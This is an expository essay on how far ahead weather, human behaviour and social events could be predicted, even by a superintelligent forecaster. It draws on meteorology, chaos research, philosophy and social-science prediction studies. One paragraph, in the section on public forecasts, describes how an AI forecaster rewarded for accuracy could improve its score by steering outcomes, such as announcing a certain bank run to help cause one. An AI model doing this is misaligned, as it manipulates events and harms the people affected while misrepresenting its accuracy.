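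The meteorologist George Craig sets the limit of a forecast at the point where the difference between two runs, measured as energy, reaches half its maximum. The squared difference between two unrelated weather maps is on average twice that between either map and the seasonal average. So at the halfway point a single run is about as far from the truth as the seasonal average is, and after that the seasonal average is the better forecast. Forecasters can delay that point by averaging many runs, which removes the details on which the runs differ. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 estimate that such averaging extends skill to about 23 days.

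All these experiments measure how fast errors grow in a model. If errors grow more slowly in the model than in the real atmosphere, the experiment overstates the horizon. The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh objected to Zhang's study because of model error. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”*, answered that this objection does not apply to the intrinsic limit. The intrinsic limit does assume a perfect model by definition, but its length in days has to be estimated with an imperfect one, so the estimate can be too long or too short.

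Coarse models seem to make the weather look somewhat more predictable than it is, which suggests that the two-week estimate is not a gross underestimate. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) added tiny errors to a model's starting conditions. After three days, the version with 20 km cells had only about a quarter as much error energy as the version with 2.5 km cells.

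These experiments suggest that a forecaster that only watches the atmosphere could make detailed mid-latitude forecasts at most about 15 days ahead, a few days further than people manage now. To gain those days, it would have to know the starting state about ten times more accurately. It might do this partly by extracting more information from existing observations, since Craig estimates that a forecast uses only the last four or five days of observations on average. But nobody has measured how much better a perfect reasoner could do with the same instruments.

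### Models that learn from past weather

Neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather now rival the models that solve the equations of physics, and use a tiny fraction of the computing power. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading forecasting centres are putting such networks into operation, and *AICON* (2026) describes one operational global model of this kind. A typical network takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, and then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next step.

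Neural networks can forecast the weather from past data alone, although many experts once thought this could not work. The networks learn general patterns of change and can apply what happened in one region to another. One earlier estimate was that forecasting from past data would need about 10³⁰ years of records, but it assumed that the forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and copy what happened next. People mistakenly applied this estimate to all methods of forecasting from past data.

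Even so, the networks have not extended the forecast horizon much. Using the usual threshold of 0.6, Hassanzadeh and colleagues measured a horizon of 9.3 days for Pangu-Weather, one of the best-known networks, and 9.1 days for a similar network of their own. Physics-based models could already forecast about ten days ahead when Zhang's team wrote, though that figure comes from a different test.

The networks might still show that the two-week limit is wrong if they forecast real weather well and small errors grow slowly in them. In 2023, Selz and Craig tested whether small errors do grow slowly. They ran Pangu-Weather and a physics-based model called ICON from the same starting states, adding differences a thousand times smaller than today's measurement uncertainty. In ICON, the differences grew very rapidly within hours, then slowed to a normal growth rate after about two days. In Pangu-Weather,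 they grew slowly from the start. After three days their energy had only about tripled, and was roughly 100,000 times less than in ICON. Taken at face value, the network's result would imply that better data could extend forecasts without limit. With differences of realistic size, the two models behaved much more alike.

In a 2026 study, Selz and Craig tested six neural networks, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast and one hybrid of network and physics. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In several, errors grew fast early on, but the growth came from numerical noise spread evenly over the map instead of from areas of rain. In two of these, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the model on a different type of processor.

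Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest an explanation that also accounts for the networks' accuracy. The training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so a network learns their average effect on large weather systems without simulating them, and it avoids the errors they would amplify. The researchers tested this on a simplified system, also from Lorenz, with 8 slow variables linked to 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them well and showed no butterfly effect. When the same kind of network was trained on all the variables at short intervals, it showed something like the butterfly effect, and its forecast errors were about seven times as large.

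The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for different time steps. Its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days when made in 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days when made in 1-hour steps, and small differences grew much faster with 1-hour steps. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), which examines four newer networks, recommends better physical constraints, but the evidence from Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggests that making a network behave more like the atmosphere could make its forecasts worse.

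The missing butterfly effect therefore reflects the training data more than the weather. A network's runs stay close together because the network simulates a smoother atmosphere than the real one. Storm clouds in the real atmosphere will still make the weather diverge from the forecast.

### Starting states fitted to later weather

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They began with the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere at 732 moments in 2020, two per day, and ran GraphCast forward from each. They compared each forecast with the weather over the following two weeks, calculated how the starting values would have to change to reduce the error, adjusted them, and repeated this many times. The final adjustments were about as large as the typical errors in such reconstructions, and they reduced the error at day ten by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case.

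For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting state to 32 days of later weather. The forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and still had detectable skill on day 33. They conclude that a model can follow the real atmosphere for over 30 days from some starting states. They think fast errors at small scales may only weakly affect large weather patterns.

Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the procedure uses the next month's weather to choose the starting state. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and leave open whether anyone could find such states in real time. A deeper problem is that chaos lets a fitting procedure steer a model towards a known outcome with only tiny changes to the starting state. Suppose someone films a ball on Heninger's pinball table and then searches for a starting position that reproduces its first eight bounces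 in a simulation. If the simulated disks are slightly the wrong size, the search may still succeed, but the position it finds will partly make up for that error and so be a poor guide to where the ball really started.

Vonich and Hakim tested whether the adjustments corrected real measurement errors by giving the same adjusted starting state to a different model, Pangu-Weather. Real corrections should help any good model. The error at day four fell by 21% in Pangu-Weather, compared with 62% in GraphCast, partly because Pangu-Weather cannot use all the variables that GraphCast does. The adjustments may well contain some real corrections, but much of the gain seems specific to GraphCast.

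The forecasts fitted to only 14 days of weather also stayed better than the unadjusted ones until nearly day 30, well past the period of the fit. Their accuracy at the end of the fit explains this more simply than true foresight would. At around two weeks, the fitted forecasts were about as accurate as ordinary forecasts are at day five. Their errors then grew at the normal rate, so they kept some skill for another couple of weeks, as ordinary forecasts do after day five.

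On average, the adjustments strengthened the circulation of air in the tropics, which may reflect a known bias in the reconstructions. A forecaster could apply this average adjustment in advance, but when Vonich and Hakim added it to every starting state, the error over 30 days fell by just 1 to 2%. Nearly all of the 86% reduction came from adjustments tailored to weather that had not yet happened.

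Vonich and Hakim's later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens their earlier case. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. The day-ten error again fell by about 86%. Adjusting only 1,536 of the model's numbers, about 0.004% of the total, removed 71% of the error. If adjusting the model works as well as adjusting the starting state, we cannot tell from a good fit which of the two was wrong.

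Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. With this rule, the adjusted starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, down from 79% without the rule, and Pangu-Weather's error by 21%, up from 14%. Vonich and Hakim say they are now less certain that their 30-day result points to a longer intrinsic limit, and they ask where meaningful fitting ends and overfitting begins. Overfitting means matching accidental features of one record that don't help predict the next.

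This challenge has not refuted the two-week limit so far, though nobody has proved the limit either. To refute it convincingly, researchers would have to find the starting states from earlier observations alone and then forecast the following month. Showing that the adjusted states agree better with independent measurements taken at the starting time would be weaker but useful evidence.

### Seasons, oceans and other domains

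The limit applies to the weather on particular days. Some parts of the climate change much more slowly, so forecasters can predict them further ahead. The best-known example is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years. The upper ocean stores a great deal of heat and releases it slowly, so forecasters can often predict an El Niño several months ahead. They can then say that a wet winter is more likely than usual in some regions.

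Averaging makes such slow influences visible. Suppose that daily temperatures typically differ from normal by 4 °C and that each spell of weather lasts about five days. A 90-day season then contains about 18 separate spells, and chance variation in the seasonal average is about 4/√18, or 0.9 °C. If an unusually warm ocean raises the whole season by 1 °C, the change is too small to notice on any particular day, but it is about as large as the chance variation in the average.

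No forecaster could predict the individual spells more than about two weeks ahead, so most of that 0.9 °C is irreducible even for one that understood the ocean perfectly. More intelligence could help only with the slow part, where there may be room for improvement because a 40-year record contains only around ten El Niños to learn from. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) trains networks on 10,000 years of simulated climate to get around this shortage.

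The limit in days does not carry over to other subjects, because it depends on how fast air moves and clouds grow. Lorenz's mechanism might carry over, but only where small errors grow faster than large ones and keep spreading to larger scales. An overheard remark can alter a friendship within a day and might, in principle, alter a government after some years. But institutions also absorb many small disturbances, as when a deputy takes over from a sick minister and the policy stays the same. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, so comparisons between world events and next month's weather, such as Daniel Reeves's, need evidence from world events.

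Weather forecasters also know an unusual amount about what they predict. They have the equations that govern the atmosphere and a worldwide network of instruments, so most of what they had left to gain was precision. Even so, a forecaster in the 1980s who thought seven days was the limit would have been wrong. Forecasters of wars and elections have no such equations and far patchier data, so much more of their error could come from ignorance. Their poor long-range record is therefore weaker evidence of a limit than the weather forecasters' record is.

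## Reasoning about human affairs: chance, reactions and rival predictors

Nobody can run a country twice from nearly identical starting states, as meteorologists can with a weather model. Claims about how far ahead one could foresee human affairs therefore depend largely on reasoning about whether tiny disturbances grow large enough to change history.

Heat keeps the atoms in a warm body moving at random, and AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), also by Heninger and Johnson, argues that even a superintelligence could never track them. Anyone who could follow every atom in a gas could use a tiny gate to let fast atoms through one way and slow ones the other. This would create a temperature difference without any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The random motion of atoms matters for history only if something magnifies it into thoughts and actions.

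### Chaos in brains and societies

Single nerve cells can be chaotic. The equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived from experiments on a squid nerve fibre can produce steady, repeating or chaotic electrical activity. Some of the laboratory conditions were far from natural, but AI Impacts also cites chaotic firing in conditions similar to those in living animals. Cells that are regular on their own can become chaotic when they are linked. In one such group of guinea pig cells, uncertainty about the cells' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

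In both salamanders and people, the retina responds in the same way to each flash of a light that flashes fewer than nine times a second. Above nine flashes a second, the response repeats only every second flash. Above 12 it repeats every fourth flash, and above 15 it is chaotic. In rabbits, the cells that process smell normally fire chaotically, but they settle into a regular rhythm when the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned. Familiar input can therefore make part of a brain more predictable for a while.

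Electrodes on the scalp record millions of cells at once, and researchers disagree about whether the whole brain's normal activity is chaotic or merely noisy. During epileptic seizures, the activity is clearly chaotic, and uncertainty about it doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A thousandfold gain in precision, or about ten doublings, would therefore extend a forecast of that activity by three to five seconds.

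AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching it within about a second. This fits the guinea pig cells, where a copy accurate to one part in a million would keep matching for 20 doublings of the error, or at most 0.2 seconds. At the seizure rate, the same copy would keep matching for 6 to 10 seconds. But both figures describe the detailed firing of cells, and much of what a person does may not depend on it. For example, someone who has walked the same route to work for years will probably do so tomorrow.

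AI Impacts also suggests why people remain partly predictable. The parts of the brain that matter for a particular act may not be chaotic, or their chaos may have stable statistics. People also predict each other by imagining themselves in each other's place, which works because human brains are alike. At longer range, this method might predict better than a detailed simulation of someone's brain cells, just as historical records predict better than a detailed weather model. A superintelligent forecaster built very differently from a brain might have to learn from observation what people can infer from their own minds.

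Nobody has shown an unbroken chain of chaos from atoms to behaviour, and a single non-chaotic level would break it. Computer chips have such a level, because a stored bit stays 0 or 1 whatever its individual atoms do. Similarly, one of the eye's light-sensitive cells can respond to a single photon, but the retina does not seem to signal the brain until it has detected about ten. AI Impacts considers an unbroken chain likely in at least some part of the brain in some circumstances, but admits that this is hard to show. Its conclusion that nobody could completely predict a brain sounds firmer than that, although a single unpredictable movement would make it true.

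There is even less evidence on societies, and the authors say they have little expertise there. Traffic flow can vary chaotically. Some researchers report chaos in financial markets, but chaos is hard to distinguish from noise in a system with so many participants. The authors leave historians to debate whether one person can have a lasting effect on history.

### The births argument

Noise can also change history without being magnified inside a brain. A tiny disturbance in the air changes the weather almost everywhere within a few weeks. Different weather changes when people go home and when couples have sex, if only by seconds. Each time, a hundred million or more sperm may compete, and tiny differences in timing and movement affect which one reaches the egg. A different sperm produces a different child, who would be only as similar to the first as a sibling and might well be of the other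 sex.

The timings below are rough estimates to illustrate the argument. Nobody has measured the whole chain.

| Time after the disturbance | What is different by then |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 weeks | The weather on most days, almost everywhere |
| 1 to 2 months | Which child most couples conceive |
| About 10 months | The first newborn babies |
| About 20 years | Young voters, workers and soldiers |
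| 40 to 60 years | Most of the people who hold power |

The world has about 130 million births a year, so within two years of the disturbance over 100 million people would exist who otherwise would not have. If the argument is right, no forecaster could describe a particular person much before their conception, and nobody today could name the leaders of 2100. But most of the people who will lead governments 30 years from now are already alive, so the argument does not rule out predicting who they will be.

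In a hereditary monarchy, the effect can come sooner. Catherine of Aragon gave birth to the future Mary I in 1516. A different sperm might have produced a healthy son, and Henry VIII's lack of one was a main reason for his break with Rome less than 20 years later.

### Narrow margins and what absorbs them

Chance can also change events within days. On 8 November 1939, a bomb that the carpenter Georg Elser had hidden in a Munich beer hall exploded 13 minutes after Adolf Hitler left. Hitler had cut his visit short to catch a train to Berlin because fog prevented him from flying. A month earlier, a forecaster who knew all about the bomb could have said how often Munich has fog in November, but not whether it would have fog that night.

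Chance can also decide very close elections. In the American presidential election of 2000, George W. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Suppose that one Florida voter in twenty, or about 300,000 people, had in effect tossed a coin. Chance alone would typically have shifted the margin by √300,000, or about 550 votes. Even a forecaster who knew every voter's leanings could not then have named the winner with confidence.

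The same calculation shows why most disturbances don't matter. If Bush had led by one percentage point, his margin would have been about 60,000 votes, more than 100 times the chance variation, and the coin tosses would almost certainly have made no difference. Random choices by many independent people largely cancel out, and the more people there are, the smaller the chance variation is relative to the total.

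This reply depends heavily on the choices being independent. If a late news story had made those 300,000 people 52% likely to choose Bush instead of 50%, his margin would have grown by about 12,000 votes. Influences that push many people in the same direction do not average out, however large the population. A forecaster relying on the law of large numbers would also have to foresee these shared influences.

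Incentives and institutions can absorb disturbances too. Alfred Russel Wallace reached the idea of natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, so biologists would probably have had the theory within a few years even if Darwin had never lived. When the price of wheat rises, farmers plant more of it, whoever they are. This argument is convincing where many people could do the same thing and have similar reasons to do it. It is much weaker for a dictator, whose decisions nobody else can easily overrule or reproduce.

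The births argument and the near misses therefore show a limit on forecasts of named people and close contests. Extending that limit to the general course of history requires knowing how often such events change something important and how long the change lasts, and nobody has good figures for either.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked historicism, the belief that the main task of social science is to predict history by finding the laws or trends behind it. He argued, without appealing to noise, that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.

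Popper defended the crucial step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full today would already have made it. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know how farming would improve. Its other example is Karl Marx, whose published account of how capitalism would collapse gave capitalists a chance to prevent the revolution he predicted.

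Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under specified conditions. His argument applies only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute objected that people make useful long-range forecasts anyway, such as climate forecasts, and that forecasting AI is harder only in degree. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, a blog post that sides with Popper, replies that climate forecasts depend on physical laws, which always hold, whereas technology forecasts depend on trends, which can stop. The contrast is less sharp than the post suggests, because the climate in 2100 also depends on future emissions, and therefore on inventions nobody has made yet.

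Popper's crucial step is weaker for a superintelligent forecaster than for people. It shows that a forecaster cannot know its own future discoveries in advance, but a superintelligent one might well make other people's discoveries before they do. A mathematics teacher can often say what a pupil will understand next year. Similarly, the forecaster could find an idea first and then estimate when human scientists would reach it. This would not work for discoveries that depend on an experiment nobody has run, or for those of rivals as capable as the forecaster. The forecaster could still predict that a problem will be solved without knowing the solution, as engineers do when they expect batteries to get cheaper.

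### Machines that defy prediction

Marx's capitalist readers had a reason to make his forecast fail, and a simple machine can make forecasts fail every time. A lamp could be wired to a forecaster's screen so that it is off at noon if the screen shows a prediction that it will be on, and on if the prediction is that it will be off. Every prediction on the screen would then be wrong, even if the forecaster knew exactly how the lamp worked.

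A counterpredictive device is built to do the opposite of whatever it is told it will do. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if Laplace's intelligence had to reveal its predictions to one. Such a device is physically possible even in a universe without chance. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, therefore distinguish an observer outside a deterministic universe, who could in principle predict everything in it, from a forecaster that is part of the universe and might not be able to.

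The lamp mainly limits what a forecaster can announce. If the forecaster knows its screen will show "on", it also knows that the lamp will be off, and it can put that correct prediction in a sealed envelope. It can also truthfully say what the lamp would do in response to each message. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and argues that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. Even if that claim is too strong, the lamp has no bearing on how far ahead someone could forecast an event that does not react to the forecast.

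### Wolpert's limits on inference

Keeping a forecast secret does not help if the question is about the forecaster's own answer. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that every device that predicts, observes or remembers has at least one yes-or-no question that it cannot be sure of answering correctly. In his framework, someone sets up a device to answer a question, and the device answers yes or no. Both the setup and the answer are physical facts about the universe that contains the device.

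To construct the unanswerable question for a prediction, Wolpert takes every state of the universe in which the device answers "yes" at noon and uses the laws of physics to work out the state each would lead to by evening. The question is whether the universe's actual evening state will be outside this group of evening states. If the device answers "yes", the actual state will be inside the group, and if it answers "no", the state will be outside, so either answer is wrong.

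Unlimited computing power does not help the device, and neither does giving it the correct answer beforehand. The proof doesn't use chaos or quantum mechanics. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that the result holds even for a universe with a finite number of possible states. Building a second machine to answer the question the first cannot doesn't help either, because the two machines together form a larger device with its own unanswerable question.

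Wolpert's theorem refutes Laplace's claim that a part of the universe could predict all of it without error. But Wolpert also proves that for any single question, some device can answer it reliably, and he notes that the limit is often irrelevant in practice. A forecaster could fail on one contrived question and still predict elections a century ahead. The theorem also applies to the next minute, the next century and the past alike, so it doesn't limit how far ahead a forecaster could predict.

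Another of Wolpert's theorems shows that if two devices can be set up independently of each other, at most one can be guaranteed to predict the other's answer. If both could, someone could set up device A to always give the same answer as B, and B to always give the opposite answer to A. Because the setups are independent, both could be done at once, and the two answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible. Both devices may still predict each other fairly well most of the time.

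### Public forecasts that come true

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people react to them. Two papers from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon, showed that such a forecast can still come true if the forecaster announces a number that remains correct after everyone has reacted to it.

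Suppose that a pollster publishes a forecast that a party will win a share p of the vote, and some voters react by moving towards the side that seems to be losing. The party's actual share is then

0.6 − 0.2p

If the pollster publishes 60%, the party gets 48%. If she publishes 40%, it gets 52%. A published forecast p comes true when p = 0.6 − 0.2p, so she would be exactly right if she published 50%.

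Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a correct public forecast always exists if the outcome has fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast. On a graph with the published forecast along the bottom and the actual outcome up the side, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere.

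This result doesn't apply to the lamp, because the lamp can only be on or off. The pollster's election has the same problem if she has to name the winner. The party loses if she publishes any share above 50% and wins if she publishes any share below it. She can correctly forecast the party's share of the vote, but any winner she implies will be wrong. Whether a public forecast can come true therefore depends partly on what the forecaster is asked to predict.

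The direction of the reaction in this example is an assumption. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* reports a survey experiment in which people became more likely to support a party that was gaining in the polls, with no evidence of sympathy for parties that were losing. With that kind of reaction, the party might get 0.4 + 0.2p of the vote. The forecast that comes true is still 50%, but a pollster who published 60% would now raise the party's share to 52%.

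Finding the right number is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera points out that the 1954 argument requires the forecaster to know how people will react, including how many will believe the forecast. In the first example, the pollster could find the number by trial, by publishing each result as her next forecast. Starting from 60%, she would publish 48%, 50.4% and then 49.92%, cutting her error to a fifth each time. But this requires people to react the same way every time. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even for an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist at all unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

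Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can learn from experience to make calibrated public forecasts, even without knowing in advance how people react and even if their reactions change abruptly. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It may have to choose its forecasts partly at random. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes about four times as many. The result is therefore much more useful for forecasting heart disease in thousands of hospital patients than for forecasting a war or revolution that happens once.

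A calibrated forecast can also be nearly worthless. Suppose the chance of a run on a bank is 20% plus 0.6 times the probability a forecaster announces. Announcing 50% makes the true chance 50%, so the forecast is calibrated, but its expected Brier score is 0.25, which a guess of 50% would get for any event. Announcing 100% raises the true chance to 80% and improves the expected score to 0.20. Announcing 0% lowers the chance to 20% and gets the same score. Perdomo proves more generally that calibrated forecasts can score this badly, explaining none of the variation in the outcome.

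The bank example shows that rewarding a forecaster for accuracy may not make it honest. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post about AI forecasters, explains that such a forecaster can raise its score by making the outcome more predictable, as well as by being accurate. It might therefore announce that a run is certain, which would help cause one. Its good record would then come partly from steering events.

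### Opponents and equals

An opponent can keep a forecaster from doing better than chance without seeing its predictions. In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If the opponent chooses by tossing a fair coin and hides the result, the forecaster has a 50% chance of guessing it, however intelligent the forecaster is. If the forecaster guesses heads 70% of the time, its chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, which is still 50%. With ten equally likely options, the chance falls to 10%.

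The limit holds only if the player randomises well. Against someone who chooses heads 60% of the time, a forecaster who notices can win 60% of the games. People who try to be random without a coin tend to switch too often, so a superintelligent forecaster would probably beat them. A player with a good source of random numbers would be safe from it, as long as the forecaster could not see the numbers or any preparations based on them. A much weaker opponent can therefore make one particular choice unpredictable with very little effort.

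Someone who randomises gives up more when some options are better than others. Suppose that a smuggler can take a good road worth 3 or a bad road worth 1, and gets nothing if a guard is waiting there. Her safest strategy is to toss two coins and take the good road only if both land heads. A guard who always waits on the bad road will be right 75% of the time, but she earns 3 when he is wrong, so she averages 0.75. If he always waits on the good road instead, she earns 1 three times in four, which also averages 0.75. The guard can therefore predict her road much better than chance and still gain nothing from it. But because she has to randomise, she averages only a quarter of what the good road is worth.

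Competition can also remove predictability even when nobody randomises on purpose. AI Impacts calls markets anti-inductive, meaning that traders who find a pattern exploit it until it disappears. A single superintelligent forecaster could profit from patterns everyone else had missed. If many were trading, they would quickly remove those patterns, and most remaining price changes would come from news none of them had foreseen. The same forecaster might therefore predict further ahead in a market of human traders than in a market of its equals. It would lose much less of its advantage on questions that nobody gains by making harder to predict, such as how many children will start school in five years.

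## Repeated experiments and prediction contests: how much of social life can be explained

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes how a team at Columbia University reran a pop chart, which nobody can do with a country's history. The team's website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Its 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download any song.

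The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. In one group, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, which the researchers called worlds, they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. The team ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a new random order for each visitor. The second time, visitors to the eight worlds saw a list with the most popular song at the top.

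The songs, the starting counts and the kind of visitor were the same in every world, so the differences between the charts measure unpredictability directly. Suppose a song wins 10% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another. A forecaster that knows everything about the song and the audience, but has to commit before anyone arrives, has no reason to forecast different shares for the two worlds. Whatever share it forecasts, its two errors add up to at least eight percentage points, so its average error is at least four. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share across all pairs of worlds, so such a forecaster's average error must be at least half that difference.

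In both experiments, a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts. It varied even more when the most popular songs were listed first. The best songs, judged by the choices of the group without counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later cited "Lockdown", by 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 among listeners who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another.

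The researchers conclude that predicting hits has inherent limits, however much skill or information a forecaster has, but their design supports a narrower claim. The worlds had the same kind of visitors but different individuals, so a forecaster who knew each person's taste and the order in which people would log on could have done better. The Music Lab therefore gives a true ceiling only for a forecaster that knows the songs and the audience as a whole, and only on this website. A later repeat with 2,930 participants whose backgrounds and tastes were quite different gave similar results, so the effect is not limited to teenagers. The researchers expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which would make hits even harder to predict. But record companies plan their advertising, and a forecaster could learn those plans in advance.

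The ceiling also applies only to forecasts made before the first download. Early success attracts more success, which makes hits hard to predict in advance but fairly easy to recognise soon after they start. Film studios, for example, have long known that a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings.

Someone who controls the counts can also steer the result. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the experimenters inverted the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

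### Perfect knowledge of a spreading post

Twitter comes closer to a real market, and its records are unusually complete. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how many times people would repost a link, using only information available before the first repost. They had 852 million posts from February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week.

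They scored the models by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for. Predicting the average every time gives an R² of about 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. If the average is also the baseline, R² equals skill.

Information about the link, such as its topic and the site it came from, was almost useless for prediction. Basic facts about the person posting it, such as the number of followers, gave an R² of nearly 0.2. Adding the number of reposts that person usually got raised R² to 0.42, and to 0.48 for the 183 million posts with complete information. That number alone predicted reposts almost as well as everything else combined. In a study of sports results and films, Sharad Goel and colleagues similarly found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, did only slightly better than simple statistical models.

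Martin and colleagues take the small gain from all the other information as a sign that much of the remaining variation is chance. They also cite earlier research on Twitter, in which predictions were almost exactly right on average for groups of posts but accounted for only about a third of the variation between individual posts. Neither observation proves that the rest is mostly chance. As with the bag of biased coins, forecasts can be right on average even when the forecaster lacks decisive facts. The models' information about a post's content came mainly from a topic label based on the headline. None of them used the article's text, which a far more capable forecaster could read, including any jokes, and understand.

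To see what perfect knowledge would yield, the team simulated an artificial network of 7 million users. Each user who shared a post passed it on to each contact with a fixed probability. A post's catchiness depended on its reproduction number, the average number of further people each sharer would prompt to share it. The team ran 1,000 sharing chains for each combination of starting user and reproduction number, or 8 billion in all. The design matches Music Lab's, except that a computer simulated the reruns. If the variance in reach among identical posts is 40% of the variance among all posts, no forecast can have an R² above 0.6.

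When every post was equally catchy, a forecaster who knew the starting user and the reproduction number could reach an R² of 0.93. When catchiness varied by 15% around an average of 0.2, the best possible R² fell to 0.60, even though differences in quality give a forecaster something to work with. This is probably because the catchiest posts produce the largest chains, which also vary the most. Small errors in judging catchiness also lowered R². In one setting, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error rose from 20% to 30% of the true value.

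The figure of 0.60 is a true ceiling for the simulated network, because the program determines every share by a random draw that no further information could help predict. On the real Twitter, someone might share a post because she is awake, is annoyed with a politician and has a friend who will laugh. The simulation assumes that a forecaster could not learn such things, but how much a forecaster could learn is the question at issue. Martin and colleagues think realistic ceilings are close to the 0.48 they achieved. Their results are compatible with that, but also with a considerably higher ceiling for a forecaster who knew more about individual users.

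### Predicting teenagers' lives

Researchers can't rerun a person's life, so they have used prediction contests instead. They reason that if hundreds of experts fail at the same task, the failure is unlikely to be any one expert's fault. The best known contest is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, and had also interviewed teachers and tested the children.

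The organisers gave the contestants 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected by the time the child was nine. They also released six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and asked for predictions for the rest. Valid entries came from 160 teams. The best R² was about 0.2 for the child's school grades and for the family's material hardship, such as going hungry or failing to pay bills. It was about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes, which were the child's grit (perseverance), whether the family was evicted, whether the main carer lost a job, and whether the main carer took part in job training.

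The organisers compared these entries with a simple model that used four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the same outcome, or a closely related one, measured at age nine. The best entries were only slightly better than this model. The entries' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the true outcomes, and combining them helped little.

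An R² of 0.05 sounds worse than it is when the event is rare. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Suppose a model could identify a tenth of all families whose risk of eviction was 22%, while the rest had a risk of about 4%. Its R² would be just 0.05. A housing charity might find such a model very useful, though it could not use the model to tell which families would lose their homes.

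The contest was also easier than real forecasting in one respect. Contestants could learn from other families' outcomes at the same age and in the same years, so their training data would have partly reflected a recession or a change in the law that affected everyone. Someone forecasting when the children were nine would not have had that information.

### Why the predictions missed

The Challenge measured how well contestants could predict outcomes with the data they had, but chance and missing information would both produce the same low scores. To investigate which was responsible, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, conducted 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately chose many children whose grades had been far better or far worse than the winning model predicted.

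They divide the error of any prediction into two parts. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for all children with the same recorded data. They call the gap between that average and the individual child's outcome irreducible error. This use of "irreducible" is much broader than the one in the dispute about foresight, because it covers everything missing from the dataset, including facts a researcher could easily have collected.

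Some of the surprises came from events after the last interview used for the predictions. A girl the researchers call Bella had a settled childhood until her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term studying in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

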